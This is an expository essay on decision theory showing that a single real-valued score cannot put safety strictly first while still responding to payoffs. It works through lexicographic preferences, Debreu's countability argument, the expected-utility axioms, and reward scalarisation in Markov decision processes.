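# Why a single real-valued score for strategies cannot put safety strictly first and still respond to ordinary payoffs

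## Ranking strategies by safety and by payoff

Decision theory studies how to choose among options, especially when their consequences are uncertain. It usually gives each option a number and recommends the option with the highest. But some decisions risk a catastrophe, such as the collapse of a bank or the ruin of an investor, that people may refuse to weigh against ordinary gains. A natural rule for these decisions puts safety strictly first, so that even the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs any gain in ordinary payoff, and payoffs count only between equally safe options.

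Under fairly mild conditions, no real-valued score can put safety strictly first and still respond to payoffs at every level of safety. If a continuous score (one that changes little when safety and payoff change little) puts safety first, it has to ignore payoffs altogether. A discontinuous score can respond to payoffs, but only at countably many safety levels, meaning levels that could be listed as first, second and so on. No such list can include every number between 0 and 1.

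### Strategies, safety levels and payoffs

A strategy is a plan that specifies what the decision-maker will do in every situation that could arise. It may include randomising, such as tossing a coin to choose between two simpler plans. Chance also affects what follows, so a strategy has a range of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The safety level, s, is the probability that the strategy never leads to the catastrophic failure, and the risk is 1 − s. The payoff, u, is the strategy's expected ordinary payoff, which is the probability-weighted average over all its outcomes, with those that end in failure counting as zero.

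Kirk (2026), in *Continuation–Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, describes a setting in which these quantities have an exact meaning. The games run over many periods and contain a set of failure states, such as bankruptcy or default, that play can enter but never leave. The failure time T is the random period in which play first reaches such a state, and it is infinite if play never does. The safety level is the probability that T is infinite. Kirk measures payoff slightly differently, averaging only over histories in which failure never happens, which means dividing u by s. This division does not change which of two equally safe strategies has the higher payoff. When failures count as zero, the safety level and payoff of a random mixture of two strategies are both, conveniently, weighted averages of the two strategies' values.

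Take three strategies, each written as (safety, payoff):

- A = (0.990, 10)
- B = (0.989, 1000)
- C = (0.990, 12)

B's payoff is a hundred times A's, but B fails one more time in every thousand tries. Under strict priority, a safer strategy always ranks higher, whatever the payoffs, so A and C both rank above B. A and C are equally safe, so C ranks above A because its payoff is higher. The full ranking is C, then A, then B. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic order because, like a dictionary, it sorts by the first criterion and uses the second only when the first is exactly tied.

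### Scores and trade-off rates

A score is a rule that gives every strategy one real number, with higher numbers being better. It represents a ranking if it gives strategy X a higher number than strategy Y exactly when X ranks above Y. The safety level is a score that never violates strict priority, but it does not represent the ranking C, A, B because it gives A and C the same number, 0.990. A score is payoff-sensitive if it gives different numbers to at least some strategies with equal safety and different payoffs, which the safety level never does.

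The most familiar payoff-sensitive score charges a penalty for failure:

u − M(1 − s)

Here M is the finite penalty for failing. A strategy that is 0.001 less safe loses 0.001 × M from its score, so its payoff has to rise by that amount to compensate. M is therefore the trade-off rate, the payoff needed to offset each unit of safety lost. A beats B only if 10 − 0.010M is greater than 1000 − 0.011M, so M has to exceed 990/0.001, or 990,000.

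| Strategy | Score if M = 100,000 | Score if M = 989,000 | Score if M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.990, 10) | −990 | −9,880 | −9,990 |
| B (0.989, 1000) | −100 | −9,879 | −10,000 |
| C (0.990, 12) | −988 | −9,878 | −9,988 |
| Order | B, C, A | C, B, A | C, A, B |

A penalty of one million gives the right order. If B's safety level were 0.989999, the payoff gap between A and B would still be 990, but the safety gap would shrink to one in a million, so M would have to exceed 990 million. For any finite list of strategies, M is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference in payoff divided by the smallest non-zero difference in safety. Fishburn (1977) notes in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories* that lexicographic preferences over a finite set always have an additive score, one that sums a separate number for each criterion. If safety gaps can be arbitrarily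 small, no single M is large enough for all of them.

Fishburn calls criteria compensatory when a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, and noncompensatory when it can't. The penalty score u − M(1 − s) is compensatory, but strict priority is noncompensatory because no payoff makes up for any loss of safety. The penalty score therefore fails, but another score might succeed, and ruling that out requires an argument about every possible score.

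### What the numbers mean

Utility is a numerical measure of preference, and it is ordinal when only the order of the numbers has meaning. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking C, A, B, and 500, 2 and −7 represent it just as well, because any increasing transformation preserves the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that an ordinal utility function exists for a finite set of options whenever the ranking is complete and transitive, meaning that it covers every pair and contains no cycles.

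Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so averaging them isn't meaningful. In the encyclopedia's example, one gamble gives an even chance of utility 2 or 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but increases the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison. Comparing expected payoffs therefore requires cardinal utility, which is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences between cardinal utilities are meaningful.

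Economists usually construct cardinal utility from lotteries, which are options that yield their possible prizes with known probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. A scale with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1 carries the same information as one with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5.

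### The axioms of expected utility

This construction takes for granted that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the assumption follows from four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Philosophers dispute this one, since some options seem too unlike each other to compare.
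- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone who violates it may pay for a series of trades that ends where it began.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The closely related Archimedean axiom requires that X, mixed with a small enough chance of Z, stays better than Y.
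- Independence: if X is better than Y, then X stays better after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some cardinal utility function, and conversely.

The lexicographic ranking of strategies meets three of the four conditions. It compares every pair of strategies and has no cycles. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two strategies with the same third strategy, each keeping probability p, multiplies the gaps in safety and payoff between them by p and changes the sign of neither. It fails continuity, as the running example shows. C ranks above A and A above B, so continuity requires some gamble between C and B to be exactly as good as A. But any gamble that includes a chance of B has a safety level below 0.990 and ranks below A, while a gamble with no chance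 of B is simply C, which ranks above A. No gamble between C and B is therefore exactly as good as A.

The penalty score follows from the axioms for investors who rank risky assets only by expected wealth and the probability of ruin. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, relies on Harry Markowitz's result that such investors, if they obey the axioms, must rank by expected wealth plus a constant times the probability of ruin, up to a change of zero and unit. Replacing wealth with payoff and the constant with −M gives u − M(1 − s). Arzac points out that on a graph of expected wealth against the probability of ruin, the combinations such an investor finds equally good form parallel straight lines. Each investor therefore requires the same increase in expected wealth to accept a given increase in risk, whatever the starting point, though the amount differs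 between cautious and reckless investors.

Expected utility therefore cannot put safety strictly first and still respond to payoffs if differences in safety can be arbitrarily small. This result doesn't rule out other real-valued scores. A score only has to put the strategies in the right order, so it can be any function that does this, including a nonlinear or discontinuous one.

### Ranking everything and choosing the best

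A score might be used to put every pair of strategies in the right order or to pick the best strategy available, and people often confuse these two tasks. Fishburn treats them as separate fields of research, theories of evaluation and models of choice respectively.

Choosing the best strategy is much less demanding than ranking them all correctly. With M at 989,000, the middle column of scores in the table, C correctly ranks first, although B wrongly ranks above A. The difference grows if the decision-maker can randomise. A mixture's score is the weighted average of the scores of its parts, so no mixture can score higher than the best of the three strategies. Any M above 988,000 puts C first among the three, and therefore first among their infinitely many mixtures.

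No finite M ranks all of those mixtures correctly. Mixing C with a one-in-a-thousand chance of B gives a safety level of 0.989999 and a payoff of 12.988. This mixture should rank below A because it is less safe, which requires M to exceed 2.988/0.000001, or 2,988,000. If the chance of B is one in a hundred thousand, M must exceed about 201 million, and the required value grows without limit as that chance shrinks. So even with only three strategies and a randomising device, no finite penalty can represent the whole ranking, although an ordinary penalty still selects the right strategy. The impossibility results concern the whole ranking unless stated otherwise.

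### Where the question arose

The problem arises in practice in investment, where A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 that investors put safety first. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) credit him with pioneering the management of disaster risk in portfolios in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*. Later writers on portfolio choice set limits on the probability of ruin. Arzac defines ruin as wealth below a survival level, at which an investor has to drastically change their usual pattern of consumption or business, as in bankruptcy, so an investor can be ruined without losing everything.

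The mathematics developed in the same years. Fishburn traces the study of lexicographic preferences largely to Felix Hausdorff's work on ordered sets, and credits Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, Melvin Hausner and John Chipman with bringing it into economics. Much of the new work came from a University of Michigan seminar on decision processes, held at Santa Monica in the summer of 1952. The papers appeared two years later as the book *Decision Processes*. Suppes (1955), in a review of the same title, picked out Gerard Debreu's paper on when a numerical function can represent a preference ordering. Debreu gave the lexicographic ordering of the points of a plane as an example of a complete ordering that no such function represents. In the same volume, Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without the Archimedean axiom, and Robert Thrall suggested applications to games in which players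 maximise one component of utility first and only then the next.

Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found finance textbooks that still presented completeness and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function. They are enough for a finite list of options, but not for the continuous ranges of options the textbooks covered.

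## A continuous score that puts safety first ignores payoffs

A continuous score that always ranks the safer strategy higher gives the same number to any two equally safe strategies, whatever their payoffs. The penalty score u − M(1 − s) fails, and replacing it with a score that uses squares, logarithms or a payoff term that levels off doesn't help if the new score is also continuous.

### The proof

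Strategies A (0.990, 10) and C (0.990, 12) are equally safe, but C has the higher payoff. Suppose a score gives A the number 4 and C the number 5. If A becomes slightly safer with the same payoff, strict priority for safety requires its score to rise above 5, even if the improvement is only one in a billion. But continuity requires the score to stay close to 4 when the improvement is small enough. A continuous score that puts safety strictly first therefore cannot rank C above A.

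The general proof has the same shape. Write V(s, u) for the score of a strategy with safety level s and payoff u. (Two strategies that agree in both get the same number from a continuous score, since there is no difference between them for the score to respond to.) Take any safety level s below 1 and any two payoffs, u and u′. Strict priority says that for every large whole number n,

V(s + 1/n, u′) > V(s, u)

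As n grows, the extra safety shrinks to zero, and by continuity the left-hand side approaches V(s, u′). Numbers that all lie above V(s, u) can come as close to it as they like, but they cannot approach anything lower. Therefore

V(s, u′) ≥ V(s, u)

The argument holds whichever payoff is larger, so we can swap u and u′ to get V(s, u) ≥ V(s, u′) as well. The two scores are therefore equal.

If s = 1, no strategy is safer, so the proof approaches s from below. A strategy with safety 1 − 1/n and payoff u′ is less safe than one with safety 1 and payoff u, so V(1 − 1/n, u′) < V(1, u). Letting n grow gives V(1, u′) ≤ V(1, u). Swapping the payoffs again gives the reverse inequality, so the two scores are equal. Payoffs therefore cannot affect the score even among strategies that carry no risk.

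The only continuous scores that put safety first are those that depend on safety alone and rise with it, such as s itself or its square. Payoffs still can't affect the score under a weaker priority rule that lets a safer strategy tie with a riskier one but never score below it. The first inequality in the proof becomes "at least as great as", and the rest is unchanged. Kirk states a related result for games with permanent failure, but also assumes that rescaling payoffs doesn't change any ranking, an assumption the proof above doesn't need.

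### Which strategies have to be available

The proof compares A and C with other strategies, so it works only if those strategies exist. For any two equally safe strategies, there must be others with nearly the same payoffs and with safety levels arbitrarily close to theirs but not equal. This is called a richness assumption.

The conclusion can fail if distinct safety levels cannot be arbitrarily close together. Suppose every safety level is a multiple of 0.001 and every payoff lies between 0 and 1000. The penalty score then ranks every pair of strategies correctly for any penalty above 1000/0.001, or one million, and it is both continuous and payoff-sensitive.

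Payoffs don't even need an upper limit. If they are never negative, the score

s + 0.001 × u/(1 + u)

does the same job, because the payoff term always stays below 0.001. On a continuous range of safety levels this score makes mistakes only between strategies less than 0.001 apart in safety. Replacing 0.001 with a billionth confines the mistakes to gaps below a billionth. They never disappear, but someone who cares only about gaps above a certain size can have a continuous score that serves them perfectly well.

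Allowing randomised strategies is usually enough to make the richness assumption true. Playing B, which is (0.989, 1000), with probability 1/n and C otherwise gives a safety of 0.990 − 0.001/n and a payoff of 12 + 988/n. This mixture is less safe than A, so it scores below A. It approaches C as n grows, so by continuity C scores no higher than A. Similarly, mixing A with a 1/n chance of B gives a strategy that is less safe than C and approaches A, so A scores no higher than C, and the two scores must be equal.

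So the three strategies and a randomising device, which already ruled out every finite penalty, also rule out every continuous score. The same argument works for any set of strategies that the decision-maker can mix freely. If the strategies differ in safety at all, a continuous score that puts safety first gives equally safe strategies the same number.

### The same conflict in expected utility

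In expected utility theory, the conflict already appears in the preferences that a score would represent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a critically unsafe outcome with an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, if neither of two lotteries p and q can lead to the unsafe outcome, mixing p with any positive chance of that outcome makes the result worse than q, even if p alone is far better than q.

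Safety First conflicts with the continuity axiom in the same way as the lexicographic ranking of A, B and C. Let p be a certain payoff of 12 and q a certain payoff of 10. Continuity requires some gamble between p and the unsafe outcome to be exactly as good as q. But a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than q, and one with no chance of it is p, which is better than q.

Safety First and the independence axiom together imply strict priority. Safety First alone compares risky lotteries only with completely safe ones, so it doesn't directly rank strategy A, which fails with probability 0.010, against strategy B, which fails with probability 0.011. Both strategies have at least a 0.010 probability of failing, and independence allows that common part to be set aside. In the remaining 0.990, A never fails, while B fails with probability 0.001/0.990, or about one in a thousand.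 By Safety First, A is better in this remainder, so by independence A is better overall.

The same steps work for any two safety levels, so Safety First and independence together imply strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues cite only Safety First at this point in their proof, but the step also needs independence, which they assume too. They keep the continuity axiom for lotteries with no risk of the unsafe outcome, and represent the whole ranking with two numbers compared in order.

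Expected utility with a finite value for failure always violates Safety First. Set the utility of failure at −F, and compare a certain 10 with a gamble that pays 12 but fails with probability ε. The gamble's expected utility is

12(1 − ε) − Fε

This is greater than 10 whenever ε is below 2/(12 + F). If F is one million, the person accepts a risk of almost one in 500,000 to gain two units of payoff. If F is one trillion, they accept about one in 500 billion. The acceptable risk shrinks as F grows but is never zero, so a person who assigns failure any finite utility will accept some risk of it for a higher payoff.

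### Is it unreasonable to refuse every price?

Some people find the continuity axiom implausible for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether any chance of death is small enough to accept in return for $10, and many people think not. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car. The example is good evidence that people don't put survival strictly first in daily life, but weaker evidence that it would be irrational to do so.

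The philosopher Larry Temkin offers a harder case for those who reject continuity. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) describes his series of incomes, which starts above $1 million a year and falls one dollar at a time to nothing. It considers the view that no chance of moving from the second income to the first is worth any risk, however small, of ending up with nothing. An extra dollar a year means very little to someone with a million, and losing everything would be terrible.

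But the series has no obvious break, which makes the view hard to combine with independence. Suppose that at every step the person finds an income exactly as good as an even chance of one dollar more or one dollar less. Then $2 is as good as an even chance of $3 or $1, and $1 is as good as an even chance of $2 or nothing. Substituting the second gamble into the first makes $2 as good as a 1/2 chance of $3, a 1/4 chance of $2 and a 1/4 chance of nothing. By independence, we can cancel the 1/4 chance of $2 against the same chance of the certain $2, so $2 is as good as a 2/3 chance of $3 and a 1/3 chance of nothing.

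Repeating this reasoning up the series makes a certain $1,000,000 as good as a gamble that yields $1,000,001 but has about a one-in-a-million chance of yielding nothing. The argument doesn't depend on even odds. If the person accepts some odds at each step, they must accept some positive risk of losing everything at the top. Anyone who accepts independence but refuses all such risks must hold that, at some one-dollar step in the series, no odds would make the gamble acceptable. Strict priority is therefore easier to defend for a failure that differs sharply from every other outcome, such as death, than for one at the end of a long run of small losses.

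### Rewards in Markov decision processes

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner observes the current state and picks an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The score of a strategy, called a policy in this field, is its expected total reward, with rewards discounted by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

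Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which goals a single reward function can express. They start with several reward functions and a rule that ranks all policies by their total under each one, for example lexicographically. Such a goal is scalarisable if some single reward function produces the same ranking. The whole ranking must match because learning algorithms often can't find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to put the imperfect ones in the right order.

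By their Theorem 1, if a goal is scalarisable, a weighted sum of the original rewards can express it. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted and the rewards as weights. The ranking depends only on the original totals, so a single reward that reproduces it must give equal totals to policies that tie on all the original ones. By linear algebra, the single total must then be a weighted sum of the original totals, possibly plus a constant.

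Corollary 2 applies this to lexicographic goals. With two rewards, whose totals are J₁ and J₂, the only candidates are scores of the form

w₁J₁ + w₂J₂

If w₂ is zero, policies that tie on J₁ get the same score even when they differ on J₂. If w₂ is positive, a gain in J₂ can outweigh a small enough loss in J₁, and mixing policies can produce losses that small. If w₂ is negative, ties on J₁ go to the policy with the lower J₂, which is the wrong one. No choice of weights works, so the goal is unscalarisable.

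The corollary has exceptions when either reward is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same total from it, or when the two rewards are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or opposite (one ranking is the reverse of the other). In these cases one reward is enough, because either the second reward never breaks a tie or the first ranks all policies equally. Skalse and Abate prove that a lexicographic goal is unscalarisable whenever it includes two nontrivial rewards that are neither equivalent nor opposite.

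Unlike the continuity proof, this result covers only scores that are expected totals of discounted rewards, but it needs no separate assumption of continuity, because weighted sums are always continuous. Its measure of safety also differs slightly from the safety level defined here. If the first reward is a penalty for entering a failure state, discounting makes a late failure count for less than an early one. The two measures rank policies the same way if failure can happen only at one fixed step, but they can disagree otherwise.

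Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, also concludes that a weighted sum consistent with a lexicographic order must give the second criterion a weight of zero. The conclusion is correct, but Aryal's explanation is not. Strict priority alone rules out a positive second weight, as it did with w₂. Aryal holds that any non-negative second weight is consistent with the order until one also requires continuity, but a weighted sum of two numbers is continuous whatever the weights, so requiring continuity rules out none of them.

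A single reward can do much more if it only has to make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that it can do this for any one policy that is stationary (it depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it never randomises). The reward is 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. A lexicographically best policy of this kind can therefore be optimal under an ordinary reward, but writing the reward this way requires already knowing the policy. The method does not work for policies that must randomise. For example, no reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

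## Discontinuous scores and the safety levels at which payoffs can count

A score with a jump in it can put safety strictly first and still respond to payoffs. Suppose payoffs are never negative, and let

- V = s for strategies with safety below 0.99
- V = 0.99 + u/(1 + u) for strategies with safety of exactly 0.99
- V = s + 1 for strategies with safety above 0.99

The fraction u/(1 + u) rises with the payoff but never reaches 1, so strategies at 0.99 score at least 0.99 and less than 1.99. Riskier strategies all score below that range and safer ones all score above it. C gets 1.913, A gets 1.899 and B gets 0.989, which is the right order.

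But payoffs count at only one safety level. B scores 0.989, the same as an equally safe strategy that pays nothing. A second jump, at 0.989, would separate them, and more jumps would make payoffs count at more levels. The number line has room for many jumps, but not for one at every safety level.

### Debreu's argument

Debreu's 1954 proof that no score represents the lexicographic order of the plane also limits how many safety levels there can be at which payoffs count. Dean gives a short version of the proof in *Utility Maximization 2*.

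Take any score that puts safety strictly first, continuous or not. If payoffs affect the score at safety level s, then at least two strategies at that level have different scores. Call the lower one low(s) and the higher one high(s), so that they mark out an interval on the number line. Now take a higher safety level, t, at which payoffs also affect the score. Every strategy at t scores above every strategy at s, so

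low(s) < high(s) < low(t) < high(t)

The intervals for different safety levels therefore never overlap. Every interval on the real line contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers, so we can pick one from each interval, and different levels get different rationals. The rationals are countable, so the payoff-sensitive levels are too. Since the numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable, payoffs cannot affect the score at every safety level.

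The argument doesn't depend on how much payoffs matter, or even on whether higher payoffs score better. It also holds under the weaker priority rule that lets a safer strategy tie with a riskier one, because two intervals might then share an endpoint, but their interiors don't overlap and each still contains a rational. The scores do have to be real numbers, since some larger number systems, which come up again with infinite penalties, have room for more intervals.

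The intervals do not overlap, so if all scores lie between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most 1. Payoffs can therefore change the score by 0.1 or more at no more than ten safety levels, and by 0.001 or more at no more than a thousand.

### Reaching the limit

Any countable set of safety levels can be payoff-sensitive. Write the chosen levels as a list s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, in any order, and build the score of a strategy with safety s from three parts:

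- s itself
- 1/2ᵏ for every listed level sₖ that is lower than s
- (1/2ᵏ) × u/(1 + u), if s is itself the listed level sₖ

The score jumps by 1/2 just above the first safety level on the list, by 1/4 just above the second, and so on. Payoffs at each listed level change the score only within the gap created by that level's jump, so they can never raise a strategy's score above that of a safer one.

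The list can contain every rational number between 0 and 1, in which case payoffs fail to affect the score only at irrational safety levels such as 1/√2. The limit to countably many levels therefore makes no difference to a decision-maker who records every safety level to finitely many decimal places, because the score ranks equally safe strategies correctly at all of those levels.

The second part of the formula has to cover the levels lower than s, which are usually not the ones earlier in the list. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, confuses the two in a similar formula for rational levels and payoffs between 0 and 1. If the list begins with 1 and then 0, Zheng's formula gives a perfectly safe strategy at most 1/4 and a strategy certain to fail at least 1/2.

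### Safety in steps

If safety comes only in steps of one thousandth, it has just 1,001 possible levels, and a simpler score reproduces the whole ranking:

V = 1000s + u/(1 + u)

This is the continuous score for stepped safety levels from the previous section, multiplied by 1,000. It gives A a score of 990.909, B 989.999 and C 990.923. If payoffs can be negative, Zheng's version replaces u/(1 + u) with arctan(u)/π, which rises with u and lies between −1/2 and 1/2.

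The score ranks these strategies correctly, but it is not an expected utility, because a mixture of two strategies can score higher than either. C mixed with a one-in-a-thousand chance of B scores 990.928, which is more than either C or B scores alone.

So once the decision-maker can randomise, the formula gives its highest score to a mixture of C with about a 1.9% chance of B, although C is safer. A score that ranks strategies correctly on a grid of safety levels can therefore misrank strategies whose safety falls between those levels. The penalty score does better here, because C still scores highest if the penalty is large enough.

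Randomising also destroys the grid itself. Playing B with probability p and A otherwise gives a safety level of

0.990 − 0.001p

As p runs from 0 to 1, the safety level takes every value between 0.989 and 0.990. Each of these mixtures has a different safety level, so s ranks them all correctly. But playing B with probability p and C otherwise gives the same safety level and a payoff that is higher by 2(1 − p). Each of the uncountably many levels above 0.989 and up to 0.990 therefore has at least two payoffs to distinguish. By Debreu's argument, no real-valued score, continuous or not, can rank all these mixtures correctly.

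This conclusion requires a stronger randomising device than the earlier ones did. Suppose the decision-maker can randomise only by tossing a fair coin, up to any fixed number of times. The available probabilities are then fractions such as 1/2, 3/8 or 5/1024, which are countable, so the safety levels are countable too. No continuous score ranks these mixtures correctly, because enough tosses can make the chance of B arbitrarily small, but the discontinuous score built from a list still ranks them correctly. Ruling out every score requires a continuum of probabilities, such as those from a spinner that can stop at any angle, or a continuum of strategies from some other source. An investor who can put any fraction of their wealth into a risky asset may have such a continuum of strategies without randomising.

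### Which rankings have a utility function

Debreu's paper also shows when a score does exist. A real-valued score represents a complete and transitive ranking if and only if there is a countable set of benchmark options such that, whenever X ranks above Y, some benchmark lies between them, possibly tying with X or Y. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this result jointly to Debreu and the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff, with origins in the work of Georg Cantor. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) explains that the condition has to allow ties because requiring a benchmark strictly in between would exclude the whole numbers, which have a score even though there is no whole number between 1 and 2.

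Mandler turns the benchmarks into a score by giving each option 2 points for each benchmark it beats, 1 for each it ties with and 0 for each that beats it. If X ranks above Y, then X gets at least as many points as Y on every benchmark, and more on the one that lies between them. An option's score is the sum of its points after they are multiplied by 1/2 for the first benchmark, 1/4 for the second and so on. This score preserves the ranking.

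Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the other direction. Starting from a score, he picks one option as a benchmark from each interval with rational endpoints that contains some option's score. This covers every pair except those with nothing ranked between them. Such pairs leave gaps in the scores. Because the gaps don't overlap, there are only countably many, so he can add an option from each end of every gap to the benchmarks.

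Strict priority with payoffs as the tie-breaker fails this test even when payoffs are limited to two possible values. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) gives an example in which the first criterion takes every value above 0 and up to 1, and the second is either 0 or 1. Nothing ranks between two options that agree on the first criterion and differ on the second, so one of the two has to be a benchmark. Each value of the first criterion therefore needs its own benchmark, and there are uncountably many such values.

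A score can give a different number to every combination of safety and payoff, so the failure doesn't come from having too many combinations to distinguish, though Mandler notes that textbooks often explain it that way. One of Mandler's constructions amounts to a list of yes-or-no questions about whether safety or payoff reaches a given fraction, with every fraction included for both. The score is the decimal whose digits are the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It rises with both safety and payoff, and no two combinations get the same number.

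It does not put safety strictly first, because some questions about payoff come before most of the questions about safety. If the first question on the list is whether safety reaches 0.5 and the second is whether the payoff reaches 100, B scores higher than A. Even when the options are points on a line, there may be no real-valued score that represents a ranking of them. In Fishburn's example, the numbers from −1 to 1 are ranked by size, ignoring the sign, and ties are broken in favour of the positive number.

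Debreu's best-known sufficient condition is that the ranking be continuous. In Dean's version, if two sequences of options approach limits, and each option in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. (This differs from the continuity axiom, which concerns gambles.) A complete, transitive and continuous ranking of the points of a plane always has a utility function. Strict priority violates continuity because slightly safer versions of A all rank above C, while A itself ranks below C.

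### More criteria and other rankings

Some decisions involve more than two criteria in order of priority. Zheng shows that a lexicographic ranking of all combinations of their values has a real-valued score exactly when every criterion except the last takes countably many values. The proof is sound despite the faulty formula. If an earlier criterion takes uncountably many values, Zheng holds the other earlier criteria fixed and applies Debreu's argument to it. If none does, the benchmarks are the combinations in which the last criterion is a rational number. Suppose X ranks above Y. If they differ only on the last criterion, there is a rational number between their last values. If they differ earlier, raising Y's last value slightly to a rational number gives a benchmark that ranks above Y but below X.

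Zheng lets the last criterion take any real value in this step, which is harmless because a score for a larger set of options also works for a smaller one. The theorem assumes that every criterion takes infinitely many values, which is more than the proof needs. If one criterion takes uncountably many values and some later criterion takes at least two, no single real-valued score can represent the ranking.

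The number of criteria matters much less. Giarlotta's *Representable Lexicographic Products* (2004) proves that even an infinite sequence of criteria has a real-valued score if each criterion takes only countably many values.

The same obstacle affects rankings whose criteria mix safety and payoff. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, considers options with two attributes, ranked by a criterion f with ties broken by a criterion g, where each criterion can depend on both attributes. In one of his examples, a car buyer ranks cars by an overall value that combines safety and mileage, and breaks ties by mileage. Banerjee's two conditions together guarantee that uncountably many values of f are each shared by options that differ in g, so Debreu's argument rules out a score. If g depends only on f, it never breaks a tie, and f itself is a score.

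Banerjee's reasoning also applies to people who have given up strict priority. Suppose someone trades safety for payoff at a fixed rate, ranking strategies by the penalty score u − M(1 − s) with M at one million, and chooses the safer strategy when two scores are exactly equal. A and a strategy with safety 0.989 and payoff 1,010 both score −9,990, so this person prefers A. If safety and payoff vary continuously, such ties occur at uncountably many values of the penalty score, and therefore no real-valued score can represent the ranking.

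## What rescaling payoffs does to a trade-off with safety

Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every payoff by 100 but shouldn't change which strategy is better. The penalty score meets this requirement if we also convert the penalty to cents. Some writers also require the ranking to stay the same when only the payoffs are rescaled. Under this stronger requirement, a continuous score that always rewards extra safety cannot trade safety for payoff.

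### Rescaling with and without the penalty

The penalty score u − M(1 − s) combines a strategy's payoff u with its safety s. With M at 100,000, strategy B, which has safety 0.989 and payoff 1000, beats strategy A, which has safety 0.990 and payoff 10. Dividing all payoffs by 100 puts A ahead, and dividing M by 100 as well restores the original order.

| Payoffs | M | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
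|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | −990 | −100 | B |
| Divided by 100 | 100,000 | −999.9 | −1,090 | A |
| Divided by 100 | 1,000 | −9.9 | −1 | B |

The order changes in the middle row because M is an amount of payoff. If the unit of payoff becomes 100 times larger and the number M stays the same, it takes 100 times as much payoff to outweigh safety.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the expected-utility ranking of strategies unchanged, but rescaling only the ordinary payoffs can change it. The zero and unit of a cardinal utility scale are arbitrary, but they must be the same for every outcome, including failure, whose utility here is −M. Adding 50 to every outcome's utility raises all scores by 50 and doesn't change the ranking. Adding 50 only to outcomes without failure affects the ranking in the same way as raising M by 50, because both widen the gap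 between success and failure by the same amount.

The same point holds for any weighted sum. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wolfert, 2026) shows that if a designer multiplies one criterion's numbers by some factor, they must divide its weight by the same factor to preserve the trade-off. A weight therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the numbers it multiplies. If two criteria each have a weight of 0.5, one can still dominate the total if its numbers vary more. Converting an entire cost model from euros to dollars, however, doesn't change which design is cheapest.

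### Why rescaling payoffs alone rules out trade-offs

Suppose a score V(s, u) meets three conditions:

- V is continuous, and it remains the same function when payoffs change scale.
- If two strategies have equal payoffs, the safer one scores higher.
- Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number never changes how two strategies compare.

The condition on equal payoffs is much weaker than strict priority. The penalty score meets it for any positive M.

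Now suppose that a riskier strategy, with safety s and payoff u, matches or beats a safer one, with safety t and payoff u′:

V(s, u) ≥ V(t, u′), where s < t

Multiplying both payoffs by a positive number k cannot change this, so

V(s, ku) ≥ V(t, ku′)

As k shrinks towards zero, so do both payoffs, and by continuity

V(s, 0) ≥ V(t, 0)

But these two strategies have the same payoff and t is safer than s, so V(t, 0) must be the higher score. This is a contradiction, so a riskier strategy can never match a safer one's score, which means safety has strict priority. By an earlier proof, a continuous score that gives safety strict priority ignores payoffs.

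The penalty score avoids the contradiction because its ranking of A and B changes as k shrinks. With M at 100,000, B's score exceeds A's by 990k − 100, so B ranks higher only when k is above about 0.101. If B had to rank higher for every positive k, however small, it would still score at least as high as A at k = 0, where both payoffs are zero and A is safer.

The lexicographic ranking also stays the same under separate rescaling, because multiplying payoffs by a positive number never changes which of two equally safe strategies pays more. Separate rescaling therefore makes payoffs irrelevant only when a continuous score has to represent the ranking.

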